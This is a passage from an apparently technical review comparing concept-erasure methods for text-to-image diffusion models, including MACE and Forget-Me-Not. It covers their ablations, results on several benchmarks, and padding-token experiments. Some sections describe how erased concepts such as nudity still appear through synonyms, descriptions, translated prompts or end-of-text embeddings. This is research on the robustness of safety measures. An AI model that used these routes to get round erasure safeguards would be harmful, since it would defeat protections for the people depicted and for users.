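| Refinement, LoRA training at uniform timesteps, weighted sum of the modules | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Refinement, LoRA training at uniform timesteps, closed-form fusion | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full method, with timesteps mostly between 200 and 400 | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The last three versions all use the masked attention loss. Compared with the refinement alone, the full method lowers recognition of the erased celebrities by another 63 percentage points and of the retained ones by only half a point. But 67.79 per cent may not be the lowest recognition rate for erased celebrities that the refinement alone can reach. Lu and colleagues say that balancing erasure and preservation is difficult with the refinement, and that it erases less when they prioritize preserving other concepts.

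The weighted sum seems to erase best, with only two of 2,500 images (0.08 per cent) recognised, but the detector also fails to recognise two-thirds of the images of people who should have been retained. If the modules have equal weights, each name gets a hundredth of the change that its own module learned, and the rest comes from modules trained on 99 other people. The erasure must then come mostly from what the modules have in common, which also affects the names of retained celebrities. A low score on the erased group is therefore weak evidence that training has singled out particular people.

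Replacing the weighted sum with the closed-form fusion, while keeping everything else the same, almost doubles recognition of retained celebrities but also makes some of the erased ones recognizable again.

Changing the timestep sampling also alters only one thing, and it improves both scores, though the reason is less clear. With 50 training steps, uniform sampling gives about 10 steps between timesteps 200 and 400, whereas MACE's density gives about 43. The improvement could come from training less on the noisier timesteps or from training more in the range that matters. Lu and colleagues believe both play a part. A longer run with uniform sampling would help separate the two effects.

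None of these versions omits the mask, so the table provides no evidence on the main difference between MACE's loss and Forget-Me-Not's.

### The missing run

The table also has no version with the attention loss but without the refinement. Arranging the results by these two components shows the gap:

| Erased celebrities recognised | Without the attention loss | With the attention loss and fusion |
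|---|---|---|
| Without the refinement | 96.48% | No result |
| With the refinement | 67.79% | 4.31% |

The published results are compatible with a missing figure of either about 4 per cent or 50 per cent. At 4 per cent, the attention loss would pass this test without the refinement. At 50 per cent, suppressing the name would work well only after the refinement had stopped other words from carrying the person's likeness.

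The refinement's own contribution is hard to interpret because it targets only words that come after the name, and in three of the five prompts the name comes last. If the refinement had no effect on those three prompts, recognition in the other two would have to fall from about 96 per cent to about 25 per cent to produce the average of 67.79. Otherwise, the refinement also changed how the network processes the names or the padding tokens. Separate results for each prompt would show which happened.

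SuPLoRA's ablation comes closest to the missing run. Tu and colleagues removed the grouping of related concepts, then the specially constructed LoRA module, then the denoising term. The remaining version trained an ordinary LoRA module for each concept with the masked attention loss and fused the modules. The published method has no refinement stage. Classifiers recognised the target in only 4.36 per cent of the images of erased concepts, so the attention loss can block a name without refinement.

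This doesn't settle the question for MACE, because the targets included objects as well as celebrities, and the test prompts had the form "a photo of the macaw". The refinement is needed least when the name comes at the end of the prompt. A prompt such as "a macaw on a branch above the river" would be a harder test of a model trained without the refinement.

### SuPLoRA's denoising term

The same ablation measures the effect of the denoising term, the diffusion loss that SuPLoRA applies outside the mask:

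| | Attention loss only | With the denoising term |
|---|---|---|
| Erased concepts recognised | 4.36% | 5.40% |
| Retained concepts recognised | 60.50% | 67.81% |
| FID on ordinary captions | 18.97 | 18.18 |
| CLIP score on ordinary captions | 29.39 | 30.18 |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. The denoising term improves both measures of ordinary images. It also helps retained concepts, but recovers only roughly a quarter of the recognition accuracy they lost in the attention training. With the unedited model, the classifiers recognised the chosen objects in 97.37 per cent of images and the chosen celebrities in 86.75 per cent, an average of about 92 per cent.

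The one-point rise for erased concepts is too small to interpret. Tu and colleagues generated eight images for each of 30 celebrities and 30 objects, so one point is about five images. Another of their tables appears to include the same model, since all its scores on other concepts match, but it lists recognition rates of 4.16 per cent for erased celebrities and 2.41 per cent for erased objects. Those rates cannot average 5.40 per cent, because both are lower.

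Tu and colleagues removed the components cumulatively, so they measured the denoising term's effect only in a version that had already lost the grouping and the special LoRA module. The full method might benefit less from the term, since the special module already protects retained concepts.

### Training only the keys or only the values

A second set of MACE runs varies which matrices the LoRA modules can change:

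| Matrices trained | Steps | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72% | 80.54% |
| Values only | 50 | 0.77% | 38.65% |
| Values only | 25 | 3.28% | 62.74% |
| Values only | 10 | 10.47% | 77.81% |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72% | 80.45% |
| Values only | 3 | 14.46% | 81.70% |
| Values only | 1 | 15.39% | 82.37% |
| Keys and values | 50 | 4.31% | 84.56% |

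The keys-only runs most closely match the usual explanation of the method. Training changes the names' keys, image positions attend to them less, and most of the likenesses disappear. The LoRA modules don't change the value matrices, so any information left in the names' values after the closed-form refinement could remain in the network. The erasure would then be a loss of prompt grounding, but these runs include no recovery test to confirm it.

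Training only the values erases more people in the same number of steps, even though the values can lower the loss only indirectly, through the queries of later layers. The low recognition rate suggests that this training changes what the names contribute to the picture, and the damage to retained celebrities suggests that the change is not very selective. The tables don't include attention weights, so they don't show whether attention to the names fell.

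Training the values for 5 steps gives almost exactly the same recognition scores for erased and retained celebrities as training the keys for 50 steps. Extending the training on the values from 5 to 50 steps lowers recognition of the erased celebrities by another 12 points, but it also lowers recognition of the retained celebrities by 42 points.

The run with one training step is the most puzzling. Refinement alone leaves 67.79 per cent of the erased celebrities' images recognisable, whereas refinement, one training step and fusion leave 15.39 per cent. One step on the attention loss probably doesn't account for the whole difference. LoRA normally starts with the column b at zero and the row d at random values. If that is the case here, the first step changes only b, and d has not yet been trained to distinguish the target tokens from other words.

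The fusion may therefore account for part of the difference, because it applies each crude module only to its own person's name. The refinement may also have used different settings in the two versions, given what Lu and colleagues say about prioritizing preservation. A run with refinement and fusion but no training steps would show how much the closed-form stages can erase alone. Without that run, we can't credit the attention loss with the full 63-point difference between the refinement and the finished method.

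Training both matrices gives the best balance, erasing more than training the keys alone and doing far less damage than 50 steps on the values alone. One possible reason is that training the keys quickly reduces attention to the name, which leaves the squared loss with only a weak gradient to change the values.

Small differences in this table are uncertain. Even if all 2,500 images in a group were independent, a score near 83 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. Images of the same person are not independent, and the table gives only one result for each setting, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. The drop to 38.65 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the two-point advantage of the full method over a single step on the values may be partly chance.

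### Forget-Me-Not: which weights and which tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared training the whole U-Net with training only its cross-attention layers. They erased broccoli and Van Gogh's style, keeping all settings the same except the number of steps, and showed images from several points in training, up to 350 steps for broccoli and 550 for Van Gogh. They also generated images of Elon Musk at the last step to check for damage to an unrelated concept.

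Training either the whole U-Net or only part of it could erase a target, but training all of it broke the model's ability to generate images after fewer training steps. With broccoli as the target, the model collapsed before the concept was fully erased. Training more of the network gives the loss more ways to destroy the features that make up a concept. But because general damage came before erasure here, a target that disappears from a model trained this way could have been lost as part of a wider breakdown.

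The comparison doesn't show that the additional layers themselves caused the collapse, because training more weights at the same learning rate can change the network more at each step. A smaller learning rate for the whole U-Net might have delayed the collapse. The cross-attention version also differs from MACE's training, because it changes the query matrices as well.

In the other comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the network and settings fixed and changed only the tokens whose attention the loss suppresses. The loss worked with the word "airplane" but failed with tokens learned by textual inversion. Whether the loss succeeds on a concept can therefore depend on the embedding that represents it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss simply finds a concept in the network and deletes it.

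This evidence covers only one object and a few pictures. The best settings may vary between tokens for the same concept, as they do between concepts, so the learned tokens might have worked with gentler training.

Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 paper compares training with and without the end-of-text token in the loss, although the public code includes that option. This comparison would help show how much of a name's influence survives in that token.

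## Benchmarks: what edited models draw when given the name

Benchmarks compare different methods on the same targets. They usually give each edited model a prompt containing the target's name and use a classifier to check whether the target appears in the image. Such a test is more useful for Forget-Me-Not than for most methods, because Zhang and colleagues published Memorization Scores for it but no recognition rates.

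### Ten kinds of object

Lu and colleagues took their objects from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, ships, trucks and six kinds of animal. For each method, they edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 ten times and erased a different class each time. The model without airplanes, for example, drew 200 images for "a photo of the airplane", 200 for each of three synonyms ("aircraft", "plane" and "jet") and 200 for each of the nine other classes. CLIP then classified all 2,600 images. The averages over the ten classes were:

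| | Erased class recognised | Synonyms recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96% | 82.56% | 96.73% |
| Ablating Concepts | 98.34% | 83.38% | 98.56% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (version ESD-u) | 18.27% | 16.26% | 86.76% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% |

To rank the methods, Lu and colleagues combine the three columns into a harmonic mean:

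H = 3 / [1/(1 − e) + 1/s + 1/(1 − g)]

Here e, g and s are the shares of images recognised for the erased class, its synonyms and the other classes. A harmonic mean is low if any part is low, so a method can't make up for failing to erase by preserving everything else. MACE scores 92.61 out of 100, Unified Concept Editing 85.48 and Forget-Me-Not 6.13.

MACE blocks synonyms almost as well as the name, although it needs no list of them. This fits the expectation that moving the key of "airplane" also moves the keys of words with similar embeddings, but the test evaluates the whole method, so the refinement and the fusion may also contribute. Some synonyms are also easier to block than others. The unedited model drew a recognisable horse in only 45.74 per cent of images when prompted with synonyms for "horse" ("equine", "steed" and "mount").

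On average, Forget-Me-Not reduced recognition by 1.7 percentage points for the class it was meant to erase and by 1.9 points for the other classes. When the target was the horse, horses remained recognisable in 99.63 per cent of images, while recognition of the other classes fell from 98.50 to 93.14 per cent. Erasure partly succeeded only for the frog, where recognition fell from 99.93 to 91.60 per cent for the word "frog" and from 92.04 to 63.61 per cent for its synonyms.

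### A hundred artists and four words for nudity

In a second test, Lu and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists from one model and tried to keep those of 100 others. They used prompts such as "Image in the style of Claude Monet" and measured the CLIP score, which should fall for the erased artists and stay the same for the others.

Forget-Me-Not scored 29.63 for the erased artists and 28.90 for the retained ones, the same as the unedited model to two decimal places. Its score on ordinary captions differed slightly from the original's (31.31 against 31.34), so the training changed the model but not its scores for artists. MACE lowered the score for erased artists to 22.59 and the score for retained artists only to 28.58. ESD-u lowered the score for erased artists further, to 19.66, but the score for retained artists also fell, to 19.55, so it damaged artists' styles in general.

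The third test concerned nudity. Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", then ran the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a public collection that tends to produce inappropriate images. A detector called NudeNet counted exposed body parts:

| | All detections | Female breasts | Female genitalia | Male genitalia | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 266 | 18 | 7 | 63 |
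| Forget-Me-Not | 424 | 155 | 17 | 2 | 59 |
| MACE | 111 | 16 | 2 | 7 | 39 |

Forget-Me-Not does better here than on objects or artists, with 43 per cent fewer detections than the unedited model. MACE has 85 per cent fewer, and more than a third of those remaining are feet, so the total overstates how much nudity is left. Its count for male genitalia didn't fall, but with only seven detections before and after, the sample is too small to conclude much. For comparison, Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had filtered the training data, still gave 586 detections.

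### Why Forget-Me-Not looks better in its own paper

The two papers report conflicting results for airplanes. Zhang and colleagues show pictures in which attention training on the word "airplane" succeeds. In Lu and colleagues' test, the model trained to erase airplanes produced a recognisable one in 96.76 per cent of images, compared with 96.06 per cent for the unedited model.

A likely reason is that Forget-Me-Not wasn't tuned for each target. It may need different settings for each one, but Lu and colleagues ran the public code with its recommended settings. For their own method, they chose the preservation weight λ₁ separately for each class.

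Training on many targets at once may explain the result for artists, but it can't explain the result for objects, since each of those models had only one class to forget. Lu and colleagues tried training Forget-Me-Not on several concepts both in sequence and in parallel, found the results similarly mediocre, and chose parallel training to save resources. They report that the method had little effect on large groups of celebrities and left images of most other people intact. Tu and colleagues also extended the method to a long list of targets, and their model produced noise. Since the same loss had such different effects, the training settings must matter a great deal.

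A rival's implementation can also make a method look worse than it is. Lu and colleagues report that Ablating Concepts left airplanes recognisable in 96.24 per cent of images and birds in 99.55 per cent. In *Semantic Surgery* (2025), which introduces a competing method, the figures are 2 per cent and zero. Different prompts or classifiers are unlikely to account for a gap that large, because the two papers' figures for another baseline, the ESD-x version of Erased Stable Diffusion, are within eight points of each other. *Semantic Surgery* leaves out Forget-Me-Not, so we don't know whether a different implementation would have improved that method's results as much.

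Measured erasure also depends on the classifier. Lu and colleagues remark that Forget-Me-Not is good at removing "specific features" of a subject but doesn't stop the model from drawing the subject. CLIP will probably still label an airplane with odd wings as an airplane, because it looks more like one than like a frog or a truck. Turning one airplane into another doesn't erase the class, but turning Elon Musk into another man, as Forget-Me-Not did, erases him by any face recogniser's standard. A method that lets the model draw something similar instead should therefore do better on identities than on broad classes of object.

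### UnlearnCanvas: half the objects, at a price

The first large independent test of Forget-Me-Not was *UnlearnCanvas* in 2024. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures of 20 objects in 60 artistic styles, each labeled with its object and style. It then erased one style or object at a time and used a classifier trained on the same pictures to identify the style and object in the edited model's images. Having both labels made it possible to check whether erasing Van Gogh's style also made the model worse at drawing dogs.

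Forget-Me-Not's unlearning accuracy on objects was 45.64 per cent, meaning that the classifier no longer found the target in that share of images. This is poor, but far better than in Lu and colleagues' test, which suggests that the method can do better than their result. The model still drew the other objects correctly in 90.63 per cent of images and the requested styles in 73.46 per cent.

Forget-Me-Not's unlearning accuracy for styles was 88.48 per cent, but much of this seems to come from general damage to the models. The edited models drew other styles correctly in only 56.77 per cent of images and objects in 46.60 per cent. Forget-Me-Not had the second-worst FID of the nine methods, at 131.37, compared with 54.21 for the best.

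Forget-Me-Not was more selective when the target was a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. It erased the combination in 45.37 per cent of images while keeping 68.73 per cent of other objects in the same style. Erased Stable Diffusion erased the combination in 91.42 per cent of images but kept 4.88 per cent of the other objects. Forget-Me-Not's reference images show both the object and the style, which may help it target the combination.

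Researchers still use *UnlearnCanvas*. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) evaluates a new method on it and lists Forget-Me-Not among the benchmark's original nine methods. *UnlearnCanvas* appeared too early to include MACE.

### EMMA: both methods on 206 targets

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia tested both methods in *EMMA*. Their 206 targets comprise 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, seven kinds of harmful content and 30 brand logos. They generated 30 images per prompt and used a different classifier for each domain. MACE ran on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Forget-Me-Not on v2.1, so each method needs comparing with its own starting model. The table converts the published scores into the percentage of images that show the named concept, before and after editing:

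| Domain | MACE, target | MACE, other concepts | Forget-Me-Not, target | Forget-Me-Not, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3 → 1.4 | 94.4 → 91.6 | 92.7 → 94.2 | 92.9 → 75.0 |
| Celebrities | 89.7 → 2.7 | 78.7 → 89.9 | 90.5 → 78.0 | 81.7 → 69.8 |
| Art styles | 67.8 → 3.6 | 67.5 → 62.4 | 52.5 → 23.8 | 53.0 → 17.2 |
| Harmful content | 52.9 → 18.6 | 95.1 → 95.3 | 33.8 → 33.3 | 94.6 → 77.2 |
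| Logos | 42.7 → 10.2 | 43.5 → 36.9 | 42.8 → 24.2 | 36.5 → 26.5 |

These figures for MACE confirm what Lu and colleagues found, and are even better for objects. The other concepts in the table are random ones from the same domain as the erased concept, except for harmful content, where they are ordinary objects. MACE preserves similar concepts less well. After it erased an object, the model drew the five most similar objects correctly in 79.4 per cent of images, down from 94.5.

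Forget-Me-Not again fails completely on objects. The classifier in this test can report several objects or none, so the failure doesn't depend on a forced choice among ten classes. The method does somewhat better on celebrities, as one would expect if it replaces a target with something similar. Its apparent success with art styles is mostly general damage to the model's handling of style, since scores fell further for the styles it should have kept than for those it was meant to erase.

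The settings may again have put Forget-Me-Not at a disadvantage. *EMMA*'s table of computing requirements lists 35 training steps for it, a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' longest run on broccoli, one of the 79 objects here. The table also lists 866 million trained parameters, about the size of the whole U-Net, although the paper's text mentions only cross-attention, and it includes textual inversion in the procedure. Training the whole U-Net and using learned tokens had both caused failures in Zhang and colleagues' ablations.

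After 35 steps, the model had lost almost a fifth of its accuracy on other objects, and the targets had not been erased. Longer training might have erased more objects, but with the same settings it would probably have ruined the model. None of these benchmarks reports a fair test, which would tune the number of steps, the learning rate and the trained layers for each target, then measure both erasure and preservation on new prompts.

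### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: longer prompts

Most of these tests use a single short sentence as the prompt, but real users write longer ones. For *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about 10,000 varied prompts for each of 33 targets. The 2025 version covers MACE and six other methods, but not Forget-Me-Not. It also measures damage to nearby concepts. For each target, it finds the 100 closest dictionary words by CLIP similarity and checks whether the edited model can still draw them.

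| Category | Target shown, unedited | Target shown, MACE | Nearby words drawn, unedited | Nearby words drawn, MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 24.1% |
| Art styles | 63.8% | 19.6% | 69.8% | 46.9% |
| Intellectual property | 68.3% | 5.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Unsafe content | 64.7% | 34.4% | 60.9% | 13.3% |

MACE remains very effective at erasing celebrities, but after it erases a style, one in five images still show it. Some of these images may be misclassified, because the vision-language model that classifies styles was right only 82.5 per cent of the time in a separate check. The side effects are much larger than in Lu and colleagues' tests, which used other celebrities or other artists as the concepts to keep. After MACE erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, "a photo of banana" produced a banana in four images out of ten instead of eight, and the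 example image Moon and colleagues print has the wrong colour.

The ranking of methods also differs between the benchmarks. MACE came first in nearly all of Lu and colleagues' comparisons. On Moon and colleagues' prompts, Receler and Erased Stable Diffusion kept the targets out of more images on average than MACE did. MACE also ranked last of the seven methods for how well its images matched ordinary captions, mainly because of the models from which it had erased unsafe content.

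The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. Lu and colleagues found 85 per cent fewer nudity detections on the I2P prompts. Moon and colleagues also ran these prompts, but the share of images showing the unsafe target fell only from 33.9 to 27.4 per cent. Their classifier, Q16, flags inappropriate content in general, and their targets include violence, so nudity is only part of what they measure.

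To make such results comparable, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, offer a program that runs twelve methods, including MACE, with the same prompts and measures. They object that researchers test methods under different conditions. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) keeps Lu and colleagues' design of 100 erased and 100 retained concepts with five prompts for each, but uses a vision-language model to identify the person in the picture. Its comparison includes neither Forget-Me-Not nor MACE.

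### Missing from the image, still in the model

The benchmarks agree that MACE almost always blocks a celebrity's name, with recognition after editing between 0.2 per cent in Moon and colleagues' test and 6.3 per cent in Tu and colleagues', and that it is least reliable on nudity and other harmful content. They also agree that Forget-Me-Not is weak on objects in every single-target test, and that it scores better on styles but heavily damages other styles.

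A high score after editing shows that a concept remains in the model, but a low score doesn't show that it is gone, partly because the classifier may be wrong. *Z-Erase* (2026) warns that detectors can miss faint traces of a concept and can mistake a ruined image for a clean erasure. In a check for *EMMA*, people labelled the objects in images from three edited models, including MACE. The overlap between these labels and CLIP's averaged 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the unedited model. Even the best classifier reached only 0.68. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the unedited model received only prompts that named the object, while the edited models also received prompts that described it without naming it.

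Even with a perfect classifier, a prompt that contains the name tests only the route that the attention loss was designed to close. *EMMA* also has prompts that avoid the name, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. In a check on ten objects, four English speakers identified every one from its description. With MACE, the percentages of images that showed the erased object were:

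| Prompt | Unedited model | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 1.4 |
| Name joined to another word, such as "cutecat" | 76.1 | 2.2 |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 29.5 |

MACE's effect extends beyond the name, since it also removes more than half of the objects that the unedited model draws from a long description. But the edited model still draws the object in 29.5 per cent of images, so it hasn't lost the ability to draw it. For many of these objects, MACE weakened the link from words to picture most for the words closest to the name.

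Translation gives a similar result for unsafe content. Moon and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The unedited model showed the unsafe target in 32.2 per cent of images and MACE's models in 35.4 per cent, so MACE no longer gave any protection. It still worked for celebrities, who appeared in 0.2 per cent of images, but a person's name is usually the same in all these languages.

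*UnlearnCanvas* also reports a problem with methods other than MACE. When six styles were erased one after another, some of the erased styles came back as the model learned to forget later ones. The paper concludes that some methods leave the ability to draw the target in the network, where further training can reactivate it.

Descriptions are a poor test of whether a model has lost a person's face, because even the unedited model produced the right celebrity in only 4 per cent of images from a short description and 7.5 per cent from a long one. MACE's figures were lower, at 2.1 and 2.4 per cent, but a model that ignored the name but was otherwise intact could have scored almost as low.

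## Experiments on padding tokens and neighbouring words

After MACE has erased an object, the edited model can often still draw it from a description that doesn't name it. Such a prompt contains no target tokens, so the object's meaning must reach the U-Net through other tokens. To find out which ones, researchers delete, swap or isolate embeddings between the text encoder and the U-Net. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where the padding repeats the end-of-text token. Researchers usually treat that token and its copies as one group, the end-of-text embeddings.

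### Deleting a word from the encoded prompt

Lu and colleagues encoded a prompt containing the word "puppy" and then overwrote the embedding of "puppy" with that of the last end-of-text token. The model still generated a puppy, so it didn't need the word's own embedding. The experiment doesn't show which other tokens carried the information, because the embeddings of the other words and dozens of padding tokens were left unchanged.

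Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, tested the word and the end-of-text embeddings separately. They began with a common failure: Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". They then set parts of the encoded prompt to zero and looked for glasses in the pictures:

| | End-of-text embeddings kept | End-of-text embeddings zeroed |
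|---|---|---|
| "glasses" kept | Glasses | Glasses |
| "glasses" zeroed | Glasses | No glasses |

Zeroing only the embedding of "glasses" resembles a perfectly successful attention suppression loss, because both remove the word's contribution to the image and leave the end-of-text embeddings unchanged. In this example, that isn't enough to erase the concept.

The evidence consists of a few pictures. Li and colleagues note that the prompt "a man" often produces glasses too, because many training photographs of men show glasses that the captions don't mention. Some of the glasses in the table may therefore come from what the model learned about men in general and not from the text. The glasses did disappear when both parts were set to zero, but zeroing so much of the prompt often changed the rest of the picture.

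The end-of-text embeddings are also highly redundant. A four-word prompt has 72 of them, but when Li and colleagues compressed these to about eight independent directions, the pictures barely changed. In another test, they replaced all the words of a longer prompt with copies of one randomly chosen end-of-text embedding, and the pictures still had similar content. If a single embedding can convey most of a prompt, deleting some of the others will remove little of the prompt's content.

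Their own remedy first shrinks the main directions that the embeddings of "glasses" and the end-of-text tokens have in common. Then, during generation, it adjusts the embeddings to weaken the attention maps of "glasses". This second step uses an attention suppression loss to change the encoded prompt instead of the network. It sometimes suppressed things that the user wanted, so they added another loss to maintain the attention on the other words.

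### Swapping the ends of two prompts

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, tested the end-of-text embeddings on a larger scale. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and exchanged the end-of-text embeddings within each pair. Stable Diffusion v1.5 usually generated a chair when given the word embeddings for the bird and the end-of-text embeddings for the chair.

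They measured how well each picture matched the two prompts in three ways: the CLIP similarity, the answers of a question-answering model called BLIP to questions such as "a blue bird?", and a rating by the vision-language model MiniGPT-4. They also swapped only the keys or only the values. In each cell, the first number is the match with the prompt that supplied the words, and the second is the match with the prompt that supplied the end-of-text embeddings:

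| What they swapped | CLIP similarity | BLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.313 / 0.188 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.62 |
| Values only | 0.254 / 0.263 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.71 |
| Keys and values | 0.236 / 0.276 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.72 |

With a full swap, the end-of-text embeddings score higher than the words on all three measures, but the words still affect the picture. Their CLIP similarity of 0.236 is well above the 0.188 that pictures in the first row scored against a prompt that contributed almost nothing. Yi and colleagues found that the words still mostly determined colours and textures, while the end-of-text embeddings determined the object and its shape.

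Swapping the keys hardly changed the attention maps, because the start token took more than 90 per cent of the weight in either case, but swapping the values changed the generated image. The values of the end-of-text embeddings therefore matter even though their attention weights are small. An attention suppression loss on the target tokens includes neither those values nor those weights.

Yi and colleagues also deleted one group of tokens at a time by replacing it with zeros:

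| Tokens kept, besides the start token | CLIP similarity to the prompt | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Words and end-of-text embeddings | 0.311 | 0.90 |
| End-of-text embeddings only | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Words only | 0.241 | 0.54 |

The model kept more than four-fifths of its BLIP score after every word was deleted. This deletion goes further than an attention suppression loss is meant to, since the loss targets only the words that name the concept.

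The end-of-text embeddings have an advantage partly because there are so many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt several times, leaving less room for padding, the words gained influence. The first few end-of-text embeddings also had more effect than the later ones. Neighbouring words should therefore matter more in long prompts, and padding should matter less.

The end-of-text embeddings had nearly their full effect in the first few denoising steps, and the rest of the prompt also acted early. When Yi and colleagues removed the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps, the pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.996 to the originals. Those 20 steps cover the timesteps below 400, and MACE trains mostly between 200 and 400, so it measures attention at a stage when the prompt barely affects the overall picture. Its edit presumably works because the earlier steps also use the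 altered matrices. However, a general similarity score can miss a change in someone's face, so Lu and colleagues may still be right that a person's identity settles late.

### A concept that no word names

The padding matters most when the prompt has no word for a loss to suppress. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used two such prompts in *TRCE*, "a photo of woman without clothes" and "a photo of man without clothes". The prompts don't contain "nude" or "naked", and neither "without" nor "clothes" means nudity on its own. The text encoder combines the words, and their combined meaning accumulates in the tokens after them.

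Such a prompt has about 70 end-of-text embeddings. Chen and colleagues set the cross-attention maps of more and more of them to zero during generation. With all these maps at zero, Stable Diffusion v1.4 still drew a woman or a man, but with clothes on. When they left one or two of the maps in place, the nudity came back.

This evidence again consists of example pictures, but it is consistent with the redundancy that Li and colleagues measured. In these pictures, the words in the prompt were enough to produce a person, but the nudity depended on the end-of-text embeddings.

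A loss on target tokens misses this route because it only lowers attention on the listed tokens, in prompts that contain them. To erase nudity, a user might list "nudity" and "naked". "A photo of woman without clothes" contains neither, so the network could still generate nudity from it even if the loss were exactly zero. When a prompt does name the concept, the loss still leaves out the columns of the attention matrix that belong to the end-of-text embeddings. Those tokens can even gain weight, as in the worked example of Musk in a garden.

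Training can still affect the end-of-text embeddings as a side effect, and some indirect evidence suggests that it does. In Tu and colleagues' ablation, the attention loss without any refinement kept the targets out of almost all images generated from prompts such as "a photo of the macaw". Yet Yi and colleagues' deletions suggest that the end-of-text embeddings of such a prompt should be able to produce a macaw without the word's own embedding.

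A likely explanation is that all the tokens share the same key and value matrices. If the end-of-text embedding of "a photo of the macaw" resembles the embedding of "macaw", an edit to these matrices aimed at the word will also change the end-of-text token's keys and values. The end-of-text embedding of "a photo of woman without clothes" probably resembles the embedding of "nudity" less closely, so an edit aimed at "nudity" would affect that token less.

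The same reasoning applies to the option in the Forget-Me-Not code that adds the end-of-text token to the loss. Zeroing one map out of 70 by hand would have no effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Training on one end-of-text token would do more, because moving its key also moves the keys of its near-copies. It could also damage the results for other prompts, since every prompt has end-of-text tokens and nothing in the loss makes the network treat those of harmless prompts differently.

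### Other encoders and other padding

*Padding Tone* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It examined six image generators and concluded that several, including Stable Diffusion 2, ignore the padding. The study encoded a prompt made up entirely of padding, then used the resulting "clean" embeddings to replace either the words or the padding of a real prompt. It used 500 prompts and generated 5,000 images for each version.

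For Stable Diffusion 2, images made with clean padding were, as a group, practically indistinguishable from normal images. Images made from the padding alone were almost unrelated to the prompt.

The contradiction mostly disappears once the end-of-text token is counted separately from the padding. Stable Diffusion 2 has one end-of-text token, followed by a different kind of padding. The model produced images with a CLIP score of 0.31 from that token alone, compared with 0.33 from the full prompt. *Padding Tone* attributes this to the token's special role in CLIP's training. The padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of copies of this informative token.

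The end-of-text option in the Forget-Me-Not code suits version 2.1 better than version 1.4, because in version 2.1 a single extra column should cover most of what the end of the prompt contributes.

The results differ again when the text encoder is trained. The developers of most generators leave the encoder frozen, so it never learns to use the padding for image generation. *Padding Tone* includes two models whose encoders were trained on images. In one of them, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, the padding alone reproduced the normal images better than the words alone did. Padding further from the prompt held less information, with CLIP scores of 0.30 for the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third. Weakening the LoRA module that adapts LLaMA to image generation left fewer padding tokens in use, so the training had put the information there.

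FLUX has frozen encoders, and its padding carries little meaning when it leaves them. But FLUX updates its text tokens in every block, so the padding can pick up information during denoising. To measure this, *Padding Tone* replaced tokens before every attention block at every step:

| Tokens kept in FLUX | CLIP score with the prompt | Similarity to the normal image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
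| Words only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Images generated from the word tokens alone match the prompt as well as images generated from the word and padding tokens together, but they lose some visual detail. With only the padding tokens, the prompt "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch" produced a cosy image that didn't match the scene. *Padding Tone* compares padding tokens to registers, where the network stores intermediate results.

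The meaning in FLUX thus stays mainly in the words, although a score of 0.22 is about halfway between an unrelated image and a full match. A loss on the target tokens should miss less of an object or a person in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Artistic styles may be harder, since they consist largely of visual detail. EraseAnything's regulariser, as printed, also lowers the attention from other text tokens to the name, which should reduce how much of the concept reaches the padding.

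The location of a concept therefore depends on the model:

| Model | Text encoder | Where the prompt's meaning sits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Frozen CLIP | The words, the end-of-text token and its copies |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen CLIP | The words and a single end-of-text token |
| LLaMA with a U-Net | Trained on images | The words and the nearer padding |
| FLUX | Frozen T5 and CLIP | Mainly the words, with visual detail in the padding |

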